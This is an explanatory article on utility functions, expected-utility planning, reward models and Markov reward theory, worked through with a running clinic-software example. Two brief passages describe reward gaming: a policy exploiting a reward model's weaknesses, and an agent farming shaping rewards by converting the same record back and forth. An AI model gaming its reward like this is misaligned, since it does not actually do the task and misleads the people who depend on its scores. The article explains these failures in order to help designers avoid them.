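# Specifying and Estimating Utility Functions for AI Planning and Reward

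## Utility, plans and reward: the basic notions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to analyse how a person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. An AI planning system can use one to score each course of action by the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and recommend the course with the highest score. Developers can also use the score as a reward when training the system to propose good plans.

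Both uses depend on two separate tasks, specification and estimation. Specification means stating, in code, text or data, which outcomes are better and by how much. Estimation means working out how good a particular plan is by that standard, with limited information and computing power. If the utility function is badly specified, excellent forecasts will make a planner more effective at bringing about the wrong outcomes.

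### Scoring a plan

An outcome is a full description of what happens, as far as it matters to the person whose preferences count. If that person minds how a result came about (whether someone lied to get it, say), then the lie is part of the outcome. A plan is a course of action laid out in advance, possibly with branches for what the planner observes on the way. The expected utility of a plan p is

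EU(p) = Σₒ P(o | p) × u(o)

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o, P(o | p) is the probability of that outcome if someone carries out the plan, and the sum runs over every outcome the plan might have.

Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, and those preferences can be entirely selfless. Jeremy Bentham and the other classic utilitarians took it to measure pleasure. Utility also differs from money, because the same sum can matter more to one person than to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts an example from Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper cannot.

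Suppose a clinic wants to replace its patient-records software and asks an AI system for a plan. The system proposes three. Plan A patches the old software. The patch works with probability 0.9, an outcome worth 60 to the clinic's manager. Otherwise nothing changes, which is worth 0. Plan B builds a new system, worth 100 if the project succeeds (probability 0.6) and 10 if it stalls halfway. Plan C installs a ready-made product. It gives a result worth 70 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the installation permanently destroys the patient records, which the manager values at −1000.

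| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 | 54 |
| B | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 | 64 |
| C | 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × (−1000) | 59.3 |

Plan B scores highest, but this result depends heavily on the utility and probability assigned to a disaster that will almost certainly not happen. If the manager had rated the disaster at −400 instead of −1000, C would score 65.3 and beat B; the two plans tie at −530. If the rating stayed at −1000 but the probability were halved to 0.5%, C would score 64.65 and again beat B.

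### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Nothing so far justifies the arithmetic. The manager could rank plans by their worst outcomes instead, or ignore every risk below two per cent, which would put C first. The best-known argument for multiplying and adding is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from preferences and derives the numbers. Take a person who compares prospects: gambles with known probabilities over a finite set of outcomes, where a sure outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. The theorem, in its usual modern form, puts four conditions (axioms) on the person's preferences:

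- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person finds one at least as good as the other, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as one that gives M with probability p and N otherwise, for any N and any p above zero.
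- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every prospect as the person does. The "if" part is straightforward, since anyone who compares expected utilities will obey the axioms. The "only if" part is surprising because the axioms don't require the person to calculate anything, yet a probability-weighted sum of utilities represents any preferences that satisfy them.

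How much this proves depends on the axioms. The money-pump argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, supports transitivity. Someone who will swap X for Y and Y for Z, but strictly prefers X to Z, should be willing to pay a little to get from Z back to X, and so ends up with the original item and less money. Completeness has weaker support. The same entry notes that many philosophers think a rational person need not be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Representing preferences with such gaps takes more than a single utility function.

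Continuity bears directly on plan C, because it implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of even a terrible outcome for the sake of an ordinary gain. Many people say they would not risk death for $10 at any odds, though they would presumably take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. If a manager really would accept no risk of losing the records, whatever the benefit, no finite number for that loss can express the manager's preferences. But a manager who says this while running the clinic on ageing hard drives already accepts some risk, so a finite number does exist, though it is difficult to find.

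Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published it in 1950, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud showed that the original proof had assumed it implicitly, by treating equally good gambles as interchangeable from the start. Independence is also the condition that people most famously violate. In a version of Maurice Allais's paradox, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain sum. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many people now choose the $2,500 gamble. The two choices differ only in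 the prize on the 66 tickets, which is always the same for both options, so by independence the preference should not have changed.

No assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts reproduces both choices. One reply is that the outcomes need fuller descriptions: ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than ending up with nothing when there was no certain option. This can reconcile the choices with the theory, but if any pattern of choice can be reconciled by redescribing the outcomes, the axioms rule out very little. An AI planner that maximises expected utility over money for someone with Allais's preferences will sometimes recommend a gamble that this person, on reflection, does not want.

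### What the numbers mean

Continuity also provides a way to measure utility, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern. An analyst fixes the utilities of two outcomes and finds that of a third by asking about gambles. In the clinic's case, with 70 and 100 fixed, the manager chooses between a certain 70 and a gamble that yields 100 unless all the records are lost. The analyst asks for the highest chance of loss at which the manager would still accept the gamble. An answer of 2.7% puts the utility of losing the records at about −1000, and an answer of 6% puts it at −400. Plans B and C tie when that utility is −530, which corresponds to an answer of about 4.8%.

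The theorem leaves the zero point and the unit of the scale free because it relies only on such comparisons. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. If we divide all the clinic's utilities by ten and add 100, the disaster moves from −1000 to 0 and the plans score 105.4, 106.4 and 105.93, in the same order as before. Only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter, so the minus sign on the disaster carried no information.

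Changing the values of outcomes can change the ranking of plans, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. If the value of plan B's success drops from 100 to 75, it is still the best outcome of all, but B now scores 49 and falls from first place to last. A planner therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes.

Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the theorem also gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The manager's 100 and a patient's 100 come from separate sets of preferences, so adding them is meaningless until somebody decides how the two scales relate. Any system that plans for a group needs such a decision, which the axioms do not provide.

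The four axioms also don't specify where the preferences come from. A person who consistently wants the patient records destroyed satisfies them as well as the manager does, and gets an equally valid utility function. The theorem turns a complete and consistent set of preferences into numbers, but it doesn't determine whether the preferences are good, whose they should be, or how to get them into a machine.

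It also takes the probabilities as given, but in real planning they are rarely known. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different set of axioms that imply both a utility function and a probability function, where the probabilities represent the chooser's own beliefs. When an AI system scores a plan, P(o | p) is in practice the system's estimate, which can be inaccurate even if it is consistent.

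### Reward, return, value and reward models

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour, uses related terms that are easily confused with these. The agent repeatedly observes something and acts. Its history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent may meet. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a policy may depend on the whole history. The clinic's plans cover one project, whereas the policy of the AI system that proposed them covers anything anyone might ask it. Proposing plan B is a single action under that policy.

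A reward is a number that an agent receives during or after its activity, and that the agent maximises or its developers use to train it. The return is the sum of the rewards along a history. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. Value, in the technical sense, is expected return, the average return over all the histories that a policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Agents commonly learn an estimate of value to predict how much reward is still to come.

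Expected return resembles expected utility, and the two can match if the preferences meet some further conditions. They can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as discounting. If the clinic gives utilities as rewards, plan A's result arrives at the first step and plan B's at the third, and the engineers have set γ to 0.9 to make training run more smoothly, then B's value is 0.81 × 64, or 51.84, which is less than A's 54. The agent therefore chooses A, although the manager prefers B. The two can also differ because reward depends on what a person or sensor registers, while utility depends on what happened. If plan C destroys the records and nobody notices for a year, the agent still receives its reward of 70, although the outcome is worth −1000 by the manager's preferences.

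A reward model is a trained model that predicts how people would score or rank behaviour. Chatbot developers use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In one example, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such things change, and the rater chose the second. A neural network then learns to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer y to answer z is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them. If one scores a point higher, raters should choose it about 73% of the time.

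That formula uses only the difference between scores, so here too the zero point is arbitrary, but the size of the difference has another meaning. In the manager's utility function, a large gap means that one outcome is much better than another, as measured by the risks the manager would run for it, whereas in a reward model it means that raters nearly always agree on the order. Raters might agree just as firmly about a trivial spelling mistake as about lost medical records, and a planner that multiplied such scores by probabilities would treat the two as equally serious.

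### Choosing a plan and training the planner

A score has two uses, whatever its source. One is to select among existing plans, as in the clinic's table. Language-model developers call this best-of-N sampling. In one experiment in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question, a reward model scored them, and the top-scoring answer counted as the response. Reward models that did well on the suite also tended to pick answers that did well on other tests, with a correlation of 0.87.

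The other use of the scores is to train the planner. It proposes plans and receives their scores as rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make high-scoring plans more probable. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because a policy optimized for the score alone may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Unlike selection, training changes what the planner will propose in future, including on problems for which nobody has scored a plan.

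A score that is ideal for selection can be poor for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this for a common family of training methods. Suppose one scorer gives plans A, B and C the scores 54, 64 and 59.3, and another, on the same overall scale, gives them 63.8, 64 and 63.9. Both put B first, so they are interchangeable for selection. But the second barely distinguishes between the plans the system tends to propose, so the system learns from it very slowly. The minimum training time in the paper's theorem scales with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises that minimum tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore train a system more slowly than one that makes many mistakes but spreads its scores out. The paper's experiments, on language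 models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported this, and in some cases a learned reward model trained a policy better than the true reward did.

### What the example leaves open

The choice between plans B and C depends on the utility assigned to the disaster, which somebody has to set. The manager chose −1000. The patients whose records are at stake might well choose a lower number, and the vendor of the ready-made product a higher one, but there is no common unit in which to average them.

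Even when the utilities are settled, the planner still has to estimate each plan's score. If disaster has a utility of −1000, plan C scores higher than plan B once the chance of disaster falls below about 0.56%. Distinguishing a 0.56% chance from a 1% chance takes much experience with installations that go wrong, which most systems asked to plan something new will not have. The remaining questions are how the planner should estimate the scores and how far anyone can trust the highest-scoring plan.

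An exact figure may not exist. The manager can be certain that losing the records would be far worse than a stalled project, yet have no answer to whether the acceptable risk is 4%, which favours plan B, or 5%, which favours plan C. If further reflection would not settle this, what should a planner do with a utility that lies between −400 and −1000?

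## How a planner scores and compares plans

Before a planner can do the arithmetic in a table like the clinic's, it has to generate candidate plans, predict each plan's possible outcomes with a model of how the world responds to actions, and assign each outcome a utility. These steps are hard because there are far more possible plans than a computer can score, and because the planner needs a source for its predictions and utilities.

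A planner needs the probability that a plan will bring about an outcome, which can differ from how often the two occur together. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) gives the example of an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a gene both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Smokers there get cancer more often than other people, but quitting would not lower anyone's risk. Similarly, if mostly well-staffed clinics commission new software, the success rate of past projects will overstate plan B's chances at an understaffed clinic.

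### From goals to utilities

Early AI planners had no utilities. They took a goal, a description of the starting situation and a list of actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. Any such sequence counted as a success, however slow or expensive. Sproull (1977), in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods*, added utility to this method and illustrated it with a standard puzzle. A hungry monkey can reach a bunch of bananas only by pushing a box under them and climbing up. If the room contains four boxes, a goal-based planner finds four plans and cannot rank them. Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and subtracted 1 for each unit of distance walked, 10 for each unit of distance pushed, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating. Box B then scores 126, C 105, D 81 and A 55. Box A scores lowest, even though it is nearest to the monkey,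 because pushing it to the bananas takes 117 off the score.

The scores can also account for failure. Suppose each box is wooden with probability 0.8 and otherwise cardboard, which collapses under the monkey. The score for the plan to use box B drops to 87, because a fifth of the time the monkey walks, pushes and climbs without success. If the planner adds a recovery plan to clear away the collapsed box and fetch box C, the score rises to 96.

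Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, explain that maximising the probability of reaching a goal is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if utility has just two levels, one for success and one for failure. The clinic's utilities have more than two levels. A planner with the goal "working records software" would pick plan C, which succeeds 99% of the time, and would treat a stalled project and the loss of every patient record as equally bad.

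Haddawy and Hanks keep the goals but give partial credit for them. If the goal is to have a block on top of a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might earn 0.7, and not putting it on any block earns 0. Credit can also fall when a goal is met late. In one of their examples, a delivery of tomatoes loses value each minute after a deadline. One plan has an even chance of delivering two tons in the first minute or one ton in each of the first two minutes. Another has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and a 60% chance of delivering both in the second. The first plan scores slightly higher, at 39.75/41 compared with 39.4/41.

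In the simplest version of this model, total utility is a weighted sum of the scores for each goal and a score for resources such as fuel. This makes the function much easier to obtain because the designer can ask about one goal at a time. But the sum is valid only if the goals contribute to utility separately. For example, a truck that is fuelled but not loaded is useless, so "fuelled" and "loaded" have to form a single goal.

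Many planners in practical use still give each action a single fixed cost, so they can't account for attitudes to risk. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) proposes a way to do so in planners that use stored recipes to break large tasks into smaller ones. Each action gets a probability distribution over costs, and a utility function represents how much the user minds high costs. For a cautious user, the planner can then choose a plan that costs more on average but is less likely to have an extremely high cost.

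### Discarding unfinished plans

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a planner cannot complete and score every one. Often it doesn't need to, because the first few steps of a plan already limit how good the whole plan can be.

Suppose the clinic's planner has scored plan B at 64 and starts on plan D, in which an outside firm rewrites the old software. The firm will accept the job with probability 0.6, and if it declines, nothing changes, which is worth 0. No outcome on the manager's scale exceeds 100, so D can score at most 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the planner can discard it along with every possible continuation. Plan E would move the records to a hospital's system. The hospital agrees with probability 0.8, so E could still reach 80, and the planner keeps it. The next step is to convert the records, which works with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves everything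 as it was. This lowers the upper bound to 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60, so the planner discards E as well. It never had to estimate whether E might destroy the records, because that risk could only lower E's score further. Discarding plans this way is safe only if 100 is the true maximum and the probabilities are right.

Sproull used such bounds to reject three of the monkey's four boxes. Box B scores 87 even if the monkey gives up after a collapse, and no recovery plan could raise any other box's score above 82.

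Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, built the idea into a planner called PYRRHUS. For each unfinished plan, PYRRHUS calculates the earliest any completion could achieve each goal and the least resources it could use. These give an upper bound on the plan's utility, and PYRRHUS drops the plan if that bound is below the utility of the best plan found so far. It assumes that the effect of every action is certain, so it compares utilities directly, without averaging over possible outcomes.

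Haddawy and Hanks report experiments on 13 cargo-delivery problems in which the deadline affected whether finding the best plan was harder than finding any plan that works. Researchers had generally expected it to be much harder. Finding the best plan was significantly easier than finding one that merely reached the goal when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it. It was harder when the deadline was so late that every sensible plan met it, presumably because fewer plans were inferior enough to discard. Search rules written for ordinary goal-based planning also helped, because they quickly led PYRRHUS to a good complete plan that it could use to reject others.

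DRIPS, a related planner that does handle uncertainty, scores vague plans before detailed ones. A plan such as "deliver by truck", with the road not yet chosen, gets a range of scores that covers every way of filling in the details. DRIPS drops the plan if the top of its range is below the bottom of another plan's. On a problem with 41 possible plans, it had to score 12. On a medical problem with more than 6,000, it eliminated 89% without scoring them individually.

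### When to ask or look first

A plan can also begin by gathering information. Suppose a technician can rehearse plan C on a copy of the patient records and learn for certain whether the installation would destroy them. Without the rehearsal, the manager's best choice is plan B, which scores 64. If the technician rehearses first, there is a 99% chance that C proves safe and the manager chooses it for a score of 70, and a 1% chance that C would destroy the records and the manager chooses B instead. The average score is 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 64 = 69.94. The rehearsal is therefore worth 5.94, and the clinic should run it if the resources it uses are worth less than that on the same scale.

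In general, for two plans B and C and an inquiry whose answer is s,

value of information = E[max(Bₛ, Cₛ)] − max(E[Bₛ], E[Cₛ])

where Bₛ and Cₛ are the plans' expected utilities once the answer is known, and E averages over the possible answers. Whatever the answer, the better of the two plans scores at least as high as B and at least as high as C. Averaged over all the answers, choosing afterwards therefore does at least as well as always taking B or always taking C, so the value is never negative. This assumes that the planner revises its probabilities correctly and that asking changes nothing else. The value is zero when the same plan would win whatever the answer, however much uncertainty the answer removes.

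The rehearsal's value depends heavily on its accuracy. If it missed half of the fatal installations, a pass would still leave about a 0.5% chance of losing the records, C would score 64.6 after a pass, and the rehearsal would be worth only 0.62. Sproull's monkey faces the same trade-off. Thumping a box to see whether it is wooden costs 10 and is always right, and it raises the plan's score from 87 to 88. Looking from across the room costs 20, is wrong one time in ten, and lowers the score to 69. Sproull's travel planner, PEGASUS, could also calculate the value of a weather report. For a flight to Rochester, New York, the report was worth 0.1 in July and 11.9 in January.

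The same arithmetic applies to questions about what somebody wants. Suppose the planner gives equal probability to the manager rating the loss of the records at −400 and at −1000. Plan C then averages 62.3, so the planner recommends B if it doesn't ask. If it asks and the answer is −400, it gains 1.3 by switching to C, while an answer of −1000 leaves the choice unchanged. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.65, about a ninth of the value of the perfect rehearsal. After that rehearsal, asking would have no value, because no plausible rating of the loss would change the choice.

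### Language models as planner, simulator and judge

Sproull had to write out by hand what every action does and what every result is worth. An agent built on a language model can get rough estimates of both by prompting the model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* to decide when an assistant should ask a user what an ambiguous request means. Their method, REVOIR, involves no training and uses the estimates only to choose the next action.

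When a question is ambiguous, the model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The program turns these ratings into probabilities. The model then drafts an answer and, acting as judge, scores it against each hypothesis. The probability-weighted average of these scores is the value of answering now. Next, the model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates a user's reply under every hypothesis, updates the probabilities, and drafts and scores a new answer. REVOIR asks the best question only if its value, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading it and replying, exceeds the value of answering now. Users set the penalty through a budget of words they are willing to read and write.

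Because one model produces the hypotheses, simulated replies and judgements, a misunderstanding in the hypotheses can easily recur in the other two. The highest of five rough scores also tends to be an overestimate.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of questions with several legitimate readings, where a separate language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495, while REVOIR's best setting scored 0.553 and asked 5.6 questions per conversation. A variant that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty never scored above 0.54, even with nine questions, which fits the point that uncertainty matters only when it affects the choice. REVOIR's improvement over answering immediately is modest, but there was little room to improve, since the same model scored only 0.619 when it was given the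 correct answer to reword. Taking a majority vote among 20 samples scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used several times as much computation.

The results were stronger on ADAPT, a 2025 benchmark in which a simulated household robot cooks for people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of unfamiliar users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even a robot that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR. REVOIR asked fewer questions because it estimated that most further questions would not improve the meal. Saving the user's time was not the reason, since the researchers had set the penalty for asking close to zero.

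REVOIR also adapted when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. A correction provides much the same information as a reply to a clarifying question, so answering first was often better. REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method tested in that comparison. Reasoning models without the explicit calculation generally asked for fewer clarifications when the researchers let them reason for longer.

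All of this evidence comes from simulated users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grader about answer quality in 41 of 57. That agreement is rather low for comparisons decided by a few hundredths of a point, unless the errors average out. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it will undervalue a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to a second question.

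### Pollock's objections

All these systems score plans separately and look for the highest score. Pollock thought this was mistaken in principle. One of his complaints was about the assumption that the plan will be carried out. An agent may adopt a plan and then find that it cannot execute it, or cannot even try. If there is a 20% chance that the clinic can't hire anyone to start plan B, and nothing changes in that case, then adopting B is worth 0.8 × 64 = 51.2, which is less than plan A's 54. This is easy to repair, as Pollock accepts, by counting "adopted but never carried out" among a plan's outcomes.

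A deeper objection, which Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, develops at length, is that there may be no best plan to find. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected utility.
2. Agents in the real world plan piecemeal. Each plan covers a limited matter, and the agent makes others as needs arise.
3. Almost any limited plan can be improved by adding steps towards some unrelated benefit, and the longer plan still competes with the original plan's rivals.

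It follows that almost every plan has a better competitor, and that the agent should adopt none of them. In the clinic, suppose renegotiating the phone contract is worth 15. Plan A plus the renegotiation scores 69 and beats plan B. Plan B plus the renegotiation scores 79 and beats that, but adding new printers to plan A would reverse the ranking again. Since an agent obviously should adopt some plans, Pollock rejects the first premise.

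Forbidding plans that bundle unrelated errands can make an agent choose a worse plan. In Pollock's example, a truck that can safely carry one ton has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. One overloaded trip is better than delivering only the gold or only the silver, but two trips are better still. The two-trip plan bundles separate errands, so the ban would rule it out and lead the agent to overload the truck. Plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence can't be extended, but comparing only those plans is impractical, because an agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would need instructions for about 10⁹⁰ situations.

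A simpler reply is to add the same extras to both sides. The phone contract adds 15 to plan A and to plan B, so B stays ahead by 10. Pollock's own proposal generalises this. The agent merges everything it has already decided to do into a master plan M, and it values a new plan P by the difference that P makes:

marginal expected value of P = EV(M + P) − EV(M)

where EV is expected value, Pollock's term for expected utility. The agent should make any change to the master plan that raises its expected value, including changes that drop old plans or add several new ones together. This can alter the clinic's ranking. If the clinic has already arranged to move offices in the month when plan B would need all its staff, and the clash would cost 12, then B adds only 52 and plan C, at 59.3, comes first. Pollock is right that a plan's score in isolation can mislead when plans interact. But the master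 plans are themselves compared by expected utility, so the objection changes what a planner should score and leaves the method of scoring alone.

Pollock's other main argument is that the search may never end. Plans can be of any length, so the agent can't check every candidate. Reasoning about a complicated world can also keep producing relevant conclusions without the agent ever knowing it has finished. Because the agent has to act at some point, it must act on the best plan it has found so far and treat that plan as provisional. Pollock distinguishes this from "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that clears a set threshold, because a satisficer would keep such a plan even after finding a better one.

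The conclusion is sound for an agent with open-ended aims, but a planner can sometimes know that a plan is the best without examining the alternatives. In one of Pollock's own puzzles, a table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that sends a robot arm to remove it. A push costs $2, and a removed block pays $100. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns. A complete policy would have to cover about 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, but people see at once that they should push each button once. The first push at a block earns $53 on average, while a second push after a failure earns only $8. Pollock would call this a toy problem, since the actions and payoffs are fixed in advance. The clinic's choice of software is closer to this puzzle than to Pollock's usual example, a robot exploring a planet.

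For cases where no such proof is available, Sproull had suggested decades earlier that a planner should aim for the best result after subtracting the cost of planning. It should continue planning only while the most it could still gain exceeds the cost of doing so. With plan B at 64 and a ceiling of 100, it could gain at most 36 more. Sproull admitted that this rule is crude, because the expected gain is usually much smaller than the maximum and is difficult to estimate. Still, a planner needs some such rule. Pollock's principle covers which plans to adopt but not when to stop planning and act, which matters when an action cannot be undone. Plan C improves on doing nothing by 59.3, so an agent with no other plan in mind would be right to adopt it. But if the agent acted at once and the installation destroyed the records, finding plan B the next day would not help.

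## When a utility function can be expressed as reward

A planner can wait for a complete outcome before evaluating that outcome's utility, but a reinforcement-learning agent usually receives reward one step at a time, and many training algorithms depend on this. A designer who has a utility function therefore has to check whether step-by-step rewards can reproduce it.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number, the reward, that the agent receives. To make this precise, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories. They then ask which of these preferences a reward can express.

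### Rewarding each change in utility

If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some reward always works. The axioms guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and reward each new step t by the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Along any history, these rewards add up to that history's utility, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once.

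The drawback is that the reward for a step can depend on everything before it. Imagine a version of plan C in which the installer always erases the patient records, but a technician can restore them if somebody copied them first. On the manager's scale, making the copy has a utility of −5, installing without a copy has a utility of −1000, and copying and then installing has a utility of 65. The formula gives a reward of −5 for making the copy, and a reward for the installation of −1000 without a copy or 65 − (−5) = 70 with one.

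Whoever computes the reward must therefore know whether somebody made a copy, perhaps months earlier. In general, they need a record of the whole history and a utility for every history that could occur. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20. Giving the entire utility as a single reward at the end would require the same record. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

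### The Markov Reward Theorem

Most practical systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, meaning what the agent has just observed and done. Bowling and colleagues proved exactly when this is enough. Preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference, if and only if every step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

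u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where u represents the preferences and is 0 for the empty history. A history of three steps then has the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). The discount may differ from step to step. If it is always 1, the rewards simply add up. A step with a discount of 0 makes everything after it irrelevant, like the end of a game.

The fifth axiom restricts how an early step can affect preferences about what follows. Putting step t in front of two continuations, A and B, may shrink the difference in value between them, but it must shrink the difference by the same factor, γ(t), for every pair, and it must never reverse which one is better. The formal axiom uses gambles to express this, so it doesn't presuppose utilities. When γ(t) is 1, it requires that someone who will get A or B on the toss of a fair coin doesn't mind which of the two has t in front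 of it.

For example, let t be a week's delay that the manager values at −2, A a successful project worth 100, and B a stalled one worth 10. The coin toss is worth (98 + 10)/2 = 54 if the delay affects only the successful project and (100 + 8)/2 = 54 if it affects only the stalled one, so the manager is indifferent, as the axiom requires.

The copying example violates the axiom. Installing is worse than doing nothing by 1000 without a copy, but better than stopping by 70 after the copy. The discount on the copying step would therefore have to be −0.07, which the axiom rules out.

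The proof that the five axioms guarantee a Markov reward is short. Start with the utility function that the first four provide, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom to two continuations, h and nothing. The difference that h makes after t must be γ(t) times the difference it makes on its own:

u(t followed by h) − r(t) = γ(t) × (u(h) − 0)

Moving r(t) to the other side gives the theorem's formula.

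The theorem also explains why the clinic's engineers were wrong to set the discount to 0.9. A manager who doesn't care when the result arrives has preferences with a discount of 1, so the engineers had given the agent a different goal from the manager's.

Adding a constant to the rewards can also change the goal. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, but an extra point of reward at every step favours longer histories. With no discounting, a project that lasts 100 steps gains 100 points.

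Designers often reward intermediate progress, because an agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on when such extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Each extra reward should equal the change in some measure of progress, so that the agent loses as much reward for undoing progress as it earned for making it. For example, if an agent earns a point for every patient record it converts to a new format, it must lose a point for every record it converts back. Otherwise it can earn unlimited points by converting the same record back and forth.

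### Adding memory or a multiplier

The copying example is easy to fix. If the agent's observations show whether a copy exists, then "install with a copy" and "install without a copy" are different steps, and a Markov reward can assign 70 to one and −1000 to the other. Bowling and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on things that the designer observes and the agent doesn't. Either way, the designer has to know in advance which facts about the past matter. If all of them do, the agent's or the designer's observations have to include the whole history.

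Preferences can also fail to fit an ordinary reward when the past doesn't affect the order of the options. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call preferences memoryless if a person in a given situation ranks the possible futures in the same order however the situation came about. They proved that such preferences, together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, lead to

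u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h)

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, including one above 1. Suppose the clinic merges with another of the same size, so that every later change affects twice as many patients. The manager may rank later projects as before but count each one double, so an upgrade worth 70 before the merger is worth 140 after it. No single reward for the upgrade expresses this, but a multiplier of 2 on the merger does.

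A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Under additivity, every multiplier is 1, so earlier events can't change how much a later step matters. If multipliers are above 1, the total over an endless history may grow without limit, and the agent may then be unable to compare its policies.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A designer may find it more natural to judge policies than histories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some choices of acceptable policies, no Markov reward gives all of them higher values than the unacceptable ones.

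Suppose the clinic has two sites, and each needs either product X or product Y. Staff move between the sites, so the manager accepts any policy that installs the same product at both and rejects any that mixes them. A Markov reward depends only on the current site and the product the agent installs there, so there are four rewards. If both matching policies score 10, the four rewards add up to 20. The two mixed policies use the same four rewards, so their scores also add up to 20, and at least one must score 10 or more. Therefore, no choice of rewards puts both matching policies above both mixed ones.

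The example in Abel and colleagues has the same structure, except that the acceptable policies take different actions in the two situations. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom. In the clinic example, whichever of X and Y is installed at the first site is also the better choice at the second, so changing the first choice reverses the preference at the second.

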